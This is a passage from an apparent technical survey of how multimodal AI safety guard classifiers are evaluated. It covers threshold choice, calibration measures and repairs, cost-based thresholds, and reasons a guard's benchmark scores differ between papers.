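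Kang and colleagues also synthesized the speech in AudioSafetyBench, using cloned and child-like voices, so it doesn't replace tests on natural recordings. It tests whether a guard accounts for who is speaking and what other sounds are present, but gives much less evidence about how guards handle sarcasm, threats in a calm voice or people talking over each other. Evaluators could measure more directly how much the sound contributes by running the same guard on natural recordings and on accurate transcripts of them. If the scores are the same, either the guard gains nothing from the sound or the test contains no harm beyond the words.

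*Omni-UBench* can't fully settle whether a guard judges the image and sound or only the text, because some of its labels come from text. Where a source had missing, conflicting or overly broad labels, Wang, Chen and colleagues had four language models relabel the items. The models read the original harmful request if there was one, and otherwise a caption of the picture or video or a transcript of the audio. Agreement between two of the four could be enough for a label. People corrected items with low agreement, but no published figure shows how often the final labels match human judgment. An angry threat and a joke can have identical transcripts. If the models labelled both safe, a guard that correctly flagged the threat from the speaker's tone would be marked wrong, while one that read only the words would not.

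## Where should the threshold be set, and can a guard's scores be read as probabilities?

A guard classifies an item as safe or unsafe by comparing its score with a threshold. Evaluators often leave the threshold at 0.5, but moving it can change a guard's F1 by more than the difference in F1 between competing guards.

### From two token values to a verdict

A language model computes its token probabilities from raw values, or logits, which can be any positive or negative number. *Shieldstral* uses only the logits of "yes" and "no":

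score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

This gives the same result as the earlier formula with the two probabilities. Only the difference between the logits matters. Writing d for z_yes − z_no,

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The score depends only on d, the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit, so logits of 4 and 2 give the same score as logits of −1 and −3, about 0.88. Shieldstral's threshold of 0.5 corresponds to d = 0, so the guard flags an item when "yes" has the higher logit.

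Suppose a guard scores ten images, four of them unsafe:

| Score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The threshold then determines every measure based on verdicts:

| Threshold | Unsafe images flagged | Safe images flagged | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
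|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 0.70 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 75% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 100% | 33% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 100% | 50% | 73% |

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or the false positive rate. In this example 0.5 is a poor choice, since 0.7 catches as many unsafe images and wrongly flags half as many safe ones. No threshold classifies all ten images correctly, because that would require the guard to score every unsafe image above every safe one, and it scored two unsafe images below a safe one at 0.90.

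Thresholds in published tests can be just as badly placed. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 guards on text, including the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, a text-only model distinct from the image guard ShieldGemma 2. On SafeRLHF, where about half the items should be unsafe, ShieldGemma's area under the precision-recall curve was 91%, against about 50% for chance. At a threshold of 0.5, its F1 was only 26%, which means it caught between 15% and 30% of the unsafe responses. The guard ranked the responses well, but most of the unsafe ones scored below 0.5.

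### What it means for a score to be a probability

A guard is well calibrated if its scores match how often content is unsafe. Of all the images that score about 0.8, for instance, about 80% should be unsafe. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a guard is from this. The evaluator sorts the items into bins by score and computes

ECE = sum over all bins of (items in bin / all items) × |unsafe share in bin − average score in bin|

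Here is an example with 100 images and three bins:

| Scores | Images | Average score | Unsafe share | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 0.05 | 10% | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| Middle | 10 | 0.50 | 40% | 10 points | 1 point |
| High | 40 | 0.95 | 75% | 20 points | 8 points |

The ECE is 11.5%. This guard is overconfident, because its high scores are too high and its low scores too low.

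Some researchers instead compare the guard's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. The two versions can give different results for the same scores. If a guard's scores are all too low, its confidence is too high when it passes an item and too low when it flags one. These errors can cancel out when both kinds of verdict fall in the same bin.

A low ECE doesn't make a guard useful, because a guard can achieve one without distinguishing harmful images from harmless ones. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, considered a program that gives every image a score of 0.403, the unsafe share in UnsafeBench's training data. The unsafe share in the test data is 0.381, so its ECE there is only 2.2%.

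Negative log-likelihood punishes confident mistakes heavily. It is the average, across all items, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the guard gave to the correct label. A guard that always answered 0.5 would score 0.69. An item that a guard got wrong with 99% confidence would add 4.6 to the sum before averaging.

Calibration matters whenever a system acts on the guard's confidence. In one mode of *SingGuard*, for example, the guard first outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and stops if that label's probability is high enough. Otherwise, it writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer. An overconfident guard would skip the reasoning on some items where reasoning would have helped.

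### How well calibrated are guards?

The first broad evidence came from text guards. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. Most guards were overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%.

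Calibration error varies widely between datasets, which an average doesn't show. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a small set of plainly harmful prompts, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. A guard can also be accurate and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get past safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

Lek and colleagues provide newer figures, averaged over seven text datasets:

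| Guard | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 19.8% | 0.64 |

LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, compares how well the text fits the labels "unsafe" and "safe" instead of predicting a verdict. Llama Guard 4 has a middling expected calibration error (ECE), but its negative log-likelihood is more than twice what it would get by always answering 0.5, so it must have made some mistakes with extreme confidence. Trusting its most certain verdicts without review would therefore be riskier than its ECE suggests.

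WildGuard's ECE on OpenAI's moderation dataset was 33.8% in the earlier study and 20.6% in the later one, even though the guard and dataset have the same names in both. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little, and the table is not evidence that guards have improved since 2024.

For images, the best evidence comes from general-purpose models. Weng and colleagues asked seven of them to answer "U" for unsafe or "S" for safe, and computed a score from the probabilities of the two letters. They tested the models on UnsafeBench and HoliSafe-Bench, a set of 4,031 images with queries, 43% of them unsafe. They also reworded the instruction 15 ways without changing the task.

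The scores depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. For the same input, the standard deviation of the score across the 15 instructions averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. The same image could score above or below a threshold because of wording unrelated to policy. With a typical instruction, a model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 points. In all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, this typical instruction gave a worse negative log-likelihood than always predicting 0.5.

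Averaging the 15 scores improved calibration without requiring labels. On UnsafeBench, the average ECE fell from 21% for one instruction chosen at random to 11% for the averaged score. This takes 15 queries per image, though averaging the scores from three instructions achieved 60% of the typical improvement in negative log-likelihood.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that text guards' scores changed when a response was paraphrased, and that smaller guards were less consistent than larger ones.

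Researchers have published very little about the calibration of dedicated image guards. Google says it provides ShieldGemma 2's "Yes" and "No" probabilities partly to allow calibration, but its model card gives only precision, recall and F1. Llama Guard 4 can read images, but Lek and colleagues tested it on text. The results for general-purpose models may not carry over to guards, because safety training could make the scores more stable or more extreme. Those results are still a reason for caution, since developers build guards from such models. SafeAtlas Guard, for example, started as Qwen3-VL, and Weng and colleagues tested three models from that family.

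SafeAtlas Guard's score is an average of five safety levels, set at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 and weighted by the probability the guard assigns to each, so the score itself is not a probability. A score of 50 could mean that the guard assigns all the probability to the middle level, or that it splits the probability evenly between the safest and least safe levels. An operator might want to treat these two cases very differently.

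Wang and colleagues did check whether people agree with the order of the scores. Five people compared 600 pairs of items and picked the riskier one or called them equal:

| Difference in score | People chose the higher-scoring item as riskier |
|---|---|
| Under 5 | 34.4% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% |

Large score differences are therefore meaningful, but choosing a threshold of 20 instead of 25 relies on a difference so small that people often can't rank the items. The test doesn't measure what share of items with a score of 60 are unsafe.

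### Repairing the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. As *UniGuard* (2026) describes it, the evaluator divides the logits by a number T, chosen on labelled data that the test doesn't use. For a yes-or-no guard,

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 (d = 3) becomes 0.82, and a score of 0.27 (d = −1) becomes 0.38. Dividing d by a positive number never changes its sign, so no score crosses 0.5. A guard with a threshold of 0.5 therefore gives the same verdicts, and its accuracy, recall and F1 don't change. The order of the scores doesn't change either. Verdicts can change only at other thresholds. At 0.9, for example, the item that scored 0.95 would be flagged before scaling but not after.

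Platt scaling adds a shift:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × d + b)))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.75, the score of the item with d = −1 rises from 0.27 to 0.56, so a guard with a threshold of 0.5 now flags it. The operator could get the same verdicts by keeping the original scores and lowering the threshold to 0.18. Moving the threshold is enough if only the verdicts matter, but Platt scaling is useful when the operator also needs to read the scores as probabilities.

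Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces the smooth curve with a step function that never decreases as the original score rises, so it can correct different ranges of scores by different amounts. With few labelled items, however, it can fit noise in the data.

Contextual calibration needs no labels. The evaluator gives the guard an input with no content, such as "N/A", measures how far its score leans towards one answer, and corrects its scores on real inputs for that lean. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that this worked well for prompts, while temperature scaling was better for responses. Contextual calibration may not suit image guards, for which the equivalent input would be a blank picture. Some models in *Omni-UBench* flagged most blank inputs while passing nearly all ordinary images, so correcting all their scores by their scores on a blank picture could make them miss harmful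 images.

Weng and colleagues tested how well a repair carries over to new data. They used UnsafeBench's 8,109 training images to choose the best combination of instruction and repair for each model. The average ECE was 4.2% on UnsafeBench's test images but 13.3% on HoliSafe-Bench. Averaging over the 15 instructions and then repairing the result gave a slightly higher ECE on UnsafeBench (4.9%) but a lower one on HoliSafe-Bench (9.7%).

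Thresholds carried over even less well. Weng and colleagues set them so that each model wrongly flagged at most 5% of the safe training images. Before any repair, the averaged score wrongly flagged 6.0% of the safe test images in UnsafeBench but 17.4% of the safe items in HoliSafe-Bench. After repair, the averaged score's rate on HoliSafe-Bench was still 17.4%, and the single instruction's was 19.5%. An operator relying on the 5% limit would have blocked more than three times that share of safe items. Part of the increase may come from the change of task, since HoliSafe-Bench labels an image together with a query.

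### Thresholds tuned to each test set

One response to this problem is to choose a new threshold for every dataset. Wang and colleagues did this for SafeAtlas Guard, choosing the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data:

| Test set | Threshold for SafeAtlas Guard |
|---|---|
| VLGuard; LlavaGuard's set; BeaverTails-V requests and responses; SPA-VL responses; HarmBench requests; SafeRLHF | 20 |
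| HarmImageTest; HarmBench responses | 25 |
| SPA-VL requests | 35 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 65 |

An item that the guard scores at 25, the second-safest level, counts as unsafe on LlavaGuard's set, while an item scored at 50, the middle level, counts as safe on OpenAI's dataset. The guard's scores don't depend on the threshold, but the two thresholds represent different policies about what counts as unsafe.

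There is a simple rule for where a threshold tuned for F1 should fall. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × true positives / (flagged items + unsafe items)

F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged items, divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of unsafe items. Flagging one more item that has probability *p* of being unsafe adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if *p* is greater than half the current F1. Lipton and colleagues showed that, for calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the best achievable F1, and is never above 0.5.

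SafeAtlas Guard's F1 on OpenAI's dataset was 76.6%, so calibrated scores would have needed a threshold of about 38, but the chosen threshold was 65. By that standard, its scores are too high for OpenAI's labels. On LlavaGuard's set, the same rule gives 36, but the chosen threshold was 20, so the scores there are too low. Seven of the 11 thresholds are 20 and none is lower, so the search may not have tried values below 20.

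Tuning a threshold on validation data is a legitimate way to measure how well a guard could do for an operator who has labelled examples and can adjust it. Many operators are in that position. The result doesn't show how the guard would do on unfamiliar data straight after installation. Measuring that would require one threshold, fixed in advance, for all 11 tasks.

The source of the validation data also matters. Where a dataset had no official validation split, Wang and colleagues used their own data. If that data gave a single threshold for all requests, it can't have produced both the 20 for HarmBench's requests and the 65 for OpenAI's. At least one of these thresholds must then have been set using data from the same source as the test, which lets the threshold fit that source's labelling rules.

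The comparison is uneven because SafeAtlas Guard's threshold was adjusted for each dataset, while the rival guards kept their built-in verdicts, and so the same threshold, throughout. Some of SafeAtlas Guard's 4.1-point lead on the tasks with images could come from this difference, but we can't tell how much from the published scores. Wang and colleagues could have avoided the problem by tuning a threshold for every guard whose token probabilities they could read, or by comparing areas under the precision-recall curve.

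### "Controversial" as a hidden threshold

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts show how much a movable line is worth. The strict reading counts them as unsafe and the loose reading as safe. Choosing between them is choosing between two thresholds, even though no number appears. Wang and colleagues report both readings on four text tasks:

| Text task | Strict | Loose | Better of the two | SafeAtlas Guard, 8 billion |
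|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests | 99.5% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 68.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 76.6% |
| HarmBench responses | 86.7% | 86.1% | 86.7% | 85.8% |
| SafeRLHF | 69.9% | 64.3% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Average | 81.1% | 82.5% | 84.2% | 83.7% |

Qwen3Guard comes second to SafeAtlas Guard when either reading is used for all four tasks. Choosing the better reading for each task would put it first by half a point. That choice relies on the test scores, so it slightly inflates Qwen3Guard's result, but it is between only two settings, whereas SafeAtlas Guard's threshold could be chosen from a whole scale.

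In *SingGuard*'s tests, too, the loose reading did better on OpenAI's dataset, but on SorryBench, another set of requests, the strict reading scored 80% and the loose one 62%. SafeAtlas Guard's unusually high threshold on OpenAI's dataset also suggests that this dataset defines unsafe content more narrowly than most of the others.

Papers handle the third answer differently. Lek and colleagues use the strict reading throughout because they found that it performed best. *Shieldstral* averages the F1 scores of the two readings. On OpenAI's dataset, averaging Wang and colleagues' figures this way would give 74.5%, a score an operator couldn't get with either setting.

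A guard's instructions can also act as an implicit threshold. Shieldstral's training instructions come in strict, moderate and lenient versions so that one model can learn from datasets with different standards. One strict version instructs the guard to flag borderline cases. An evaluator who changes the wording from lenient to strict may therefore move the line between safe and unsafe even if the score threshold stays at 0.5.

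### Setting a threshold from costs

An operator's threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If *c* is again the cost of a miss relative to a wrong flag, and an item has a probability *p* of being unsafe, passing it costs *p* × *c* on average and flagging it costs 1 − *p*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > 1 / (1 + c)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad, it should be 0.09. These thresholds work only if the scores are calibrated, which is the main practical reason to correct scores that aren't.

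Tuning a threshold for F1 also sets how much a miss counts relative to a wrong flag, usually without anyone choosing that ratio. If the scores are calibrated and the best achievable F1 is 80%, the threshold is 0.4. That is right for an operator who considers a miss 1.5 times as bad as a wrong flag, a ratio few operators would choose for child safety.

The consequences of errors can differ between harms, so one guard may need several thresholds. ShieldGemma 2 gives a separate score for each policy, which would let an operator set a low threshold for dangerous content and a higher one for gore.

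A threshold must also change when prevalence changes. Scores calibrated on a test set reflect the share of unsafe items there. To convert them, the operator works with odds, meaning the probability of unsafe divided by the probability of safe:

odds in traffic = odds in test set × (prevalence odds in traffic / prevalence odds in test set)

If 40% of the test items are unsafe but only 1% of the traffic is, this divides the odds by 66. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the test set, but in traffic the same image has only a 12% chance of being unsafe. The threshold on the original scores has to rise accordingly:

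| Cost of a miss, relative to a wrong flag | 40% unsafe, as in the test set | 10% unsafe | 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

An operator who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would set a threshold of 0.09 on the test set. If the operator kept that threshold where only 1% of images are unsafe, the guard would flag images with as little as a 1 in 660 chance of being unsafe.

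The conversion assumes that real traffic differs from the test set only in its proportions of safe and unsafe items. Everyday safe images are rarely like the safe images in the test set, so the operator should check the new threshold on real traffic.

The operator also needs to know the prevalence of unsafe content, which is often unknown, as Lek and colleagues point out. LLaDA-Guard's default threshold assumes that safe and unsafe content are equally common. Measuring prevalence is laborious when unsafe content is rare. At 0.1% prevalence, a random sample of 1,000 items would contain about one unsafe item.

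The false positive rate is much easier to estimate in that situation, because almost all the traffic is safe. If 0.1% of traffic is unsafe and the guard flags 1% of it, the false positive rate must be between 0.9% and 1%. An operator can therefore choose a threshold that keeps the number of wrong flags tolerable by counting flags, with hardly any labelling. To measure recall at that threshold, the operator still needs a separate collection of unsafe items that resembles what users actually send.

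## Why does the same guard get different scores in different papers?

Thresholds explain some of the disagreement between papers, but a guard's scores also differ when it runs on its default settings. On VLGuard, LlavaGuard has an F1 of 37% in tests by Wang and colleagues, 50% in *SingGuard* and 56% in *PGuard*, while Llama Guard 4 has 64%, 65% and 65% in the same three papers. Whatever differed between the papers affected LlavaGuard's score much more than Llama Guard 4's.

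### The same guard on the same test

The table gives F1 in percent. The "elsewhere" column has the developers' own results for GuardReasoner-VL and LLaVAShield, Song and colleagues' result for Llama Guard 4, and the result in *Shieldstral* for LlavaGuard.

| Guard | Test set | Wang and colleagues | *SingGuard* | *PGuard* | Elsewhere | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | VLGuard | 63.9 | 65.1 | 65.0 | | 1.2 |
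| Llama Guard 4 | BeaverTails-V requests | 42.5 | | 42.6 | | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | BeaverTails-V responses | 51.8 | 51.8 | 51.5 | | 0.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | MM-SafetyBench | | 61.5 | 60.8 | | 0.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | SPA-VL requests | 60.6 | | 53.5 | | 7.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | UnsafeBench | | 48.5 | 32.6 | 7.1 | 41.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | VLGuard | 35.6 | 34.2 | | | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | BeaverTails-V responses | 34.4 | 34.4 | | | 0.0 |
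| GuardReasoner-VL, 7 billion | VLGuard | 89.8 | 90.3 | | | 0.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7 billion | BeaverTails-V responses | 52.5 | 54.2 | | | 1.7 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7 billion | HarmImageTest | 62.4 | | | 71 | 9 |
| LLaVAShield | VLGuard | 88.2 | 90.1 | | 90.5 | 2.3 |
| LLaVAShield | BeaverTails-V responses | 64.0 | 64.1 | | | 0.1 |
| LlavaGuard | VLGuard | 36.7 | 50.0 | 55.7 | | 19.0 |
| LlavaGuard | BeaverTails-V responses | 48.4 | 55.0 | | | 6.6 |
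| LlavaGuard | UnsafeBench | | 57.8 | 58.2 | | 0.4 |
| LlavaGuard | LlavaGuard's own set | 75.6 | | | 81.4 | 5.8 |

In 14 of the 17 rows, the guard received the kind of input its developers built it for. In 11 of those 14, the scores differ by at most 2.3 points, even though separate teams ran the tests. In the other three rows, an image guard classified requests or responses, or a conversation guard classified images with no conversation, and the scores differ by 7, 19 and 41 points.

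Text guards show the same stability. Qwen3Guard scores 68% on OpenAI's moderation dataset in all three papers under the strict reading of its "controversial" label. Rerunning a guard on the same items in its usual format therefore adds little error, so a large gap between papers needs a specific explanation.

*Omni-UBench* has no row in the table because it tests a different group of guards. Its scores would also be hard to compare with the others, because Wang, Chen and colleagues relabelled some of the items, so a test set with the same name can have different reference labels.

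### Requests or responses?

Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 98.9% for LLaVAShield on the requests in BeaverTails-V and 64.0% on the responses. They used the same guard and harness (the code, prompts and parsing rules for running a test) for both, so the 35-point gap comes from what the guard had to judge. Part of the gap arises because every request is labeled unsafe, so a guard can't lose points for wrongly flagging a safe one. The larger GuardReasoner-VL also drops by 35 points, from 87.5% to 52.5%, but Llama Guard 4 rises from 42.5% to 51.8%.

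*SingGuard* has only one column for BeaverTails-V, which almost certainly contains response results. Its scores for both Llama Guards and LLaVAShield are within about 0.1 points of the response scores from Wang and colleagues, and its setup has guards judge the request, image and response together. A reader who compared LLaVAShield's 64.1% in that column with Wang and colleagues' 98.9% for requests would wrongly conclude that the two papers disagree.

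*SingGuard* has a single SPA-VL column, which also seems to report scores on responses. GuardReasoner-VL scores 69.8% there. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it scores 73.0% on responses and 83.1% on requests, so the *SingGuard* figure is closer to the response score.

### Which version of the test set?

Evaluators can score guards on VLGuard's 1,000 test images or on the 1,558 image-instruction pairs made from them. A guard that flags everything gets an F1 of 61% on the images and 78% on the pairs.

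The papers describe VLGuard differently:

| Paper | Description of VLGuard |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Requests with images |
| *SingGuard* | 1,000 test items, under tests with text and images |
| *PGuard* | User queries with images |
| *Shieldstral* | 1,000 prompts |
| Zhu and colleagues | A test of images alone |
| *Omni-UBench* | 43% unsafe, under image benchmarks |

The figure of 1,000 could be the number of images or the number of unsafe pairs, but *SingGuard* can't have used only the unsafe pairs. Precision on such a set is always 100%, so LLaVAShield's F1 of 90.1% would imply a recall of 82%, but its developers measured 98.7%. The 43% in *Omni-UBench* is close to the share of harmful images in the test split (44%) and far from the share of unsafe pairs (64%), which suggests that the labels apply to images rather than pairs.

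For an image guard, the choice of version could produce the whole gap in the first example. Suppose a guard ignores the instructions and flags 43% of VLGuard's harmful images and 8% of its harmless ones. Its F1 would be 37% on the pairs, matching LlavaGuard's score from Wang and colleagues, and 56% on the images, matching its score in *PGuard*. The score is lower on the pairs because many harmless images come with instructions that make the pair unsafe.

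The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, *PGuard* would have had to score LlavaGuard against the image labels and Llama Guard 4 against the pair labels, because Llama Guard 4 scored about the same in both papers and was therefore probably tested on the same items. That would be reasonable for an image guard, but the paper puts both scores in one column of query results.

The versions of SPA-VL differ in size. Wang and colleagues used the one prepared for GuardReasoner-VL, which has 3,282 items, while *SingGuard* lists 7,530. The safe and unsafe labels may differ too, because SPA-VL itself has none. That could explain why Llama Guard 4's scores on SPA-VL requests in *PGuard* differ by 7 points from those Wang and colleagues measured. The same two teams got almost identical scores for Llama Guard 4 on BeaverTails-V, so their test harnesses are an unlikely cause.

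The effect is larger on HarmBench, a text set. With "controversial" counted as safe, Qwen3Guard scored 98.6% on HarmBench requests in tests by Wang and colleagues and 84.0% in *SingGuard*. GuardReasoner-VL also scored lower in *SingGuard*, at 92.1% compared with 98.3%. Both guards scored nearly the same in the two papers on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which suggests that the papers used different selections of HarmBench requests.

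Missing images probably matter less. *Shieldstral* tested LlavaGuard on the 720 images still available from LlavaGuard's 824-image test set and got 81.4%, while Wang and colleagues got 75.6%. Suppose half of the 720 images are unsafe and the guard's precision and recall are equal. For its score to fall to 75.6%, the guard would have to get at least 55 of the 104 missing images wrong and catch no unsafe ones among them. That is implausible, since it catches about four in five of the unsafe images in the 720. For UnsafeBench, *Shieldstral* used 2,037 images instead of 2,040, a difference too small to matter.

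### Which version of the guard?

LlavaGuard's two scores on its own test set may come from different versions of the model. Wang and colleagues specify version 1.2, while *Shieldstral* gives only the model's name and size. No paper covered here compares two versions, so we can't tell from them how much the version changes the score.

The size of the model also affects the score. On BeaverTails-V responses, Wang and colleagues report 64.8% for the smaller GuardReasoner-VL and 52.5% for the larger one. A paper that cites a score for "GuardReasoner-VL" without giving the size could be off by about 12 points.

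Settings can also differ within one model. *Shieldstral* ran Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety with its written reasoning off for standard harm categories and set to high for custom ones, so a score for that guard is incomplete without the reasoning setting.

### Input a guard was not built for

Llama Guard 4's three scores on UnsafeBench are the most inconsistent in the table, even though the guard and the images are supposed to be the same each time. The guard caught fewer than 10% of the unsafe images in the test where its F1 was 7.1%, and at least 32% in the test where its F1 was 48.5%.

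The most likely cause is that each team gave the guard different text with the image. An evaluator who tests a conversation guard with only a picture must decide whether the user's message contains the picture alone, adds a neutral sentence such as "Describe this image", or asks whether the picture is acceptable. The evaluator must also decide whether to keep Meta's list of hazards or replace it with another policy. Any of these choices could change the verdict. This explanation is an inference, because the published scores can't show which one did.

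Llama Guard 3 Vision's scores also differ between papers. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.0% on all three of their image sets, so it correctly flagged almost nothing. Liu and colleagues got 0.5% on one of those sets, HarmImageTest. But *SingGuard* reports scores of 43% on UnsafeBench and 83% on sexual images. HarmImageTest includes UnsafeBench images, and sexual content is one of UnsafeBench's categories, so a guard that recognizes sexual images in one harness should catch at least some of them in another.

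Image guards have the opposite problem when a test includes text. On SPA-VL requests, LlavaGuard scored 59.3% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 25.6% in *PGuard*. If all the requests are harmful, those scores correspond to recalls of 42% and 15%. Wang and colleagues gave LlavaGuard the text as well as the image, and also ran it on text-only tasks. If *PGuard* gave it only the image, LlavaGuard would have missed harm that appears in the text, since many of the images are harmless. SPA-VL's uncertain labels may explain some of the gap, but Llama Guard 4's scores on the same requests differ by only 7 points between the two papers.

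SafeGuard-VL, another image guard, shows the same pattern. Its scores in Wang and colleagues' paper and in *SingGuard* differ by 7 points on VLGuard and 6 points on BeaverTails-V responses, while the conversation guards' scores on both benchmarks are nearly the same in the two papers.

### How the harness reads an answer

Evaluators can run each guard in its own format or use one format for all of them. Wang and colleagues read each guard's native output and apply its own decision rule. *PGuard* uses the developers' released weights and default settings where they exist. *SingGuard* sends every model through one shared interface and looks for "safe" or "unsafe" at the start of the answer.

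A shared interface puts the same question to every model, but some models were never trained to answer in the required form. ShieldGemma 2 normally answers "Yes" or "No", so its score from a shared interface partly measures how well it handles a new format. Each guard has the best chance of scoring well in its native format, but the guards may then be applying different policies. Native-format results are more useful to an operator who plans to install a guard as supplied, while an operator who will write a policy needs results obtained with that policy.

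A harness can also read the wrong part of an answer. WildGuard, a text guard, gives separate verdicts on the request, the response and whether the assistant refused. Its F1 on requests is similar in two papers, but its F1 on responses is not:

| WildGuard's task | *SingGuard* | *PGuard* |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest requests | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| WildGuardMix requests | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 72.5% | 72.4% |
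| XSTest responses | 59.3% | 91.2% |
| WildGuardMix responses | 51.9% | 72.1% |

Different test items probably don't explain the 32-point gap, since Qwen3Guard scored 77.8% in *SingGuard* and 78.1% in *PGuard* on the same WildGuardMix responses. The pattern would fit if *SingGuard*'s program counted WildGuard's verdict on the request as its verdict on the response, because the guard would then seem to flag safe refusals of harmful requests. Only the raw outputs could confirm this, but a gap this large is hard to explain without some fault or difference in the harness.

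Scores also differ because papers treat answers with no verdict differently. *SingGuard* counts them as wrong, while Chi and colleagues counted GPT-4o's refusals as "unsafe". In an invented test with 40 unsafe and 60 safe images, a model refuses to answer for 10 of the unsafe images and 5 of the safe ones. It flags as unsafe 24 of the other unsafe images and 4 of the other safe ones.

| Rule for the 15 refusals | F1 |
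|---|---|
| Leave them out | 83% |
| Count them as "unsafe" | 82% |
| Count them as "safe" | 71% |
| Count them as wrong | 66% |

The rule alone changes the score by 17 points. Counting refusals as wrong is the harshest choice, because every refusal becomes either a miss on an unsafe image or a false positive on a safe one. This is defensible for a guard, since a product can't act on an answer without a verdict. But many products would block the content when there is no verdict, and counting refusals as "unsafe" is more realistic for them. Leaving refusals out inflates the score of a model that refuses to judge the hardest images.

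The rule matters most for general-purpose models, which sometimes decline to discuss harmful material, and should matter little for guards that reliably answer with one of two words.

### Why did GPT-5.1 score only 54% on UnsafeBench?

Changing only the prompt can also change a score. In 2024, Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4V on the same UnsafeBench images and labels with three different prompts, and its F1 was 61%, 68% and 71%. Many papers claim a new best result with a lead smaller than that 10-point range. Weng and colleagues' experiments with 15 prompt wordings suggest that newer models are sensitive to wording too.

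*SingGuard* reports an F1 of 54.3% on UnsafeBench for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released about two years after GPT-4V. Taken at face value, this score means GPT-5.1 is 17 points worse than GPT-4V with its best prompt, and slightly worse than a program that flags every image, which would score about 55% on the test set.

GPT-5.1's other scores in *SingGuard* rule out some explanations:

| Image set | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
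|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | 86.3% | 82.4% |
| Hateful memes | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| Weapons | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| Crime scenes | 84.0% | 62.0% |
| Violence | 87.7% | 90.3% |
| UnsafeBench | 54.3% | 72.1% |

Poor vision doesn't explain GPT-5.1's low score on UnsafeBench, because the model clearly recognizes harmful images. Frequent refusals or unreadable answers are also unlikely causes, because they should have lowered its score on sexual and violent images too. The shared interface doesn't keep every model's score low, since Qwen3-VL-235B scored 72% with it. Gemini 3 Pro also did poorly on UnsafeBench, scoring 50% there but at least 74% on every other image set.

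The best remaining explanation is that GPT-5.1 and UnsafeBench use different criteria for what is unsafe. UnsafeBench's categories include spam, deception and images that are merely shocking, while the other five sets each cover one fairly concrete kind of harm. If GPT-5.1 was instructed through the shared interface to apply *SingGuard*'s taxonomy, or was left to use its own judgment, it could have classified as safe many images that UnsafeBench labels unsafe. With a precision of 90%, for example, an F1 of 54.3% would mean a recall of 39%.

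GPT-5.1 could also have flagged nearly everything in UnsafeBench, including the safe images that resemble unsafe ones. Its high scores on the other sets make this less likely, but the F1 alone can't rule it out. Publishing precision and recall would show whether this happened. Running GPT-5.1 with Qu and colleagues' prompts would show how much of the 17-point difference comes from the prompt and policy. Until someone does this, the 54% isn't evidence that newer models are worse at judging images.

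### Developers' results and outside results

For some guards, the developer's score and an outside score come from the same public test set, but for others the developer used a private one.

| Guard | Developer's result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVAShield | 90.5% on VLGuard | 88.2% and 90.1% on VLGuard |
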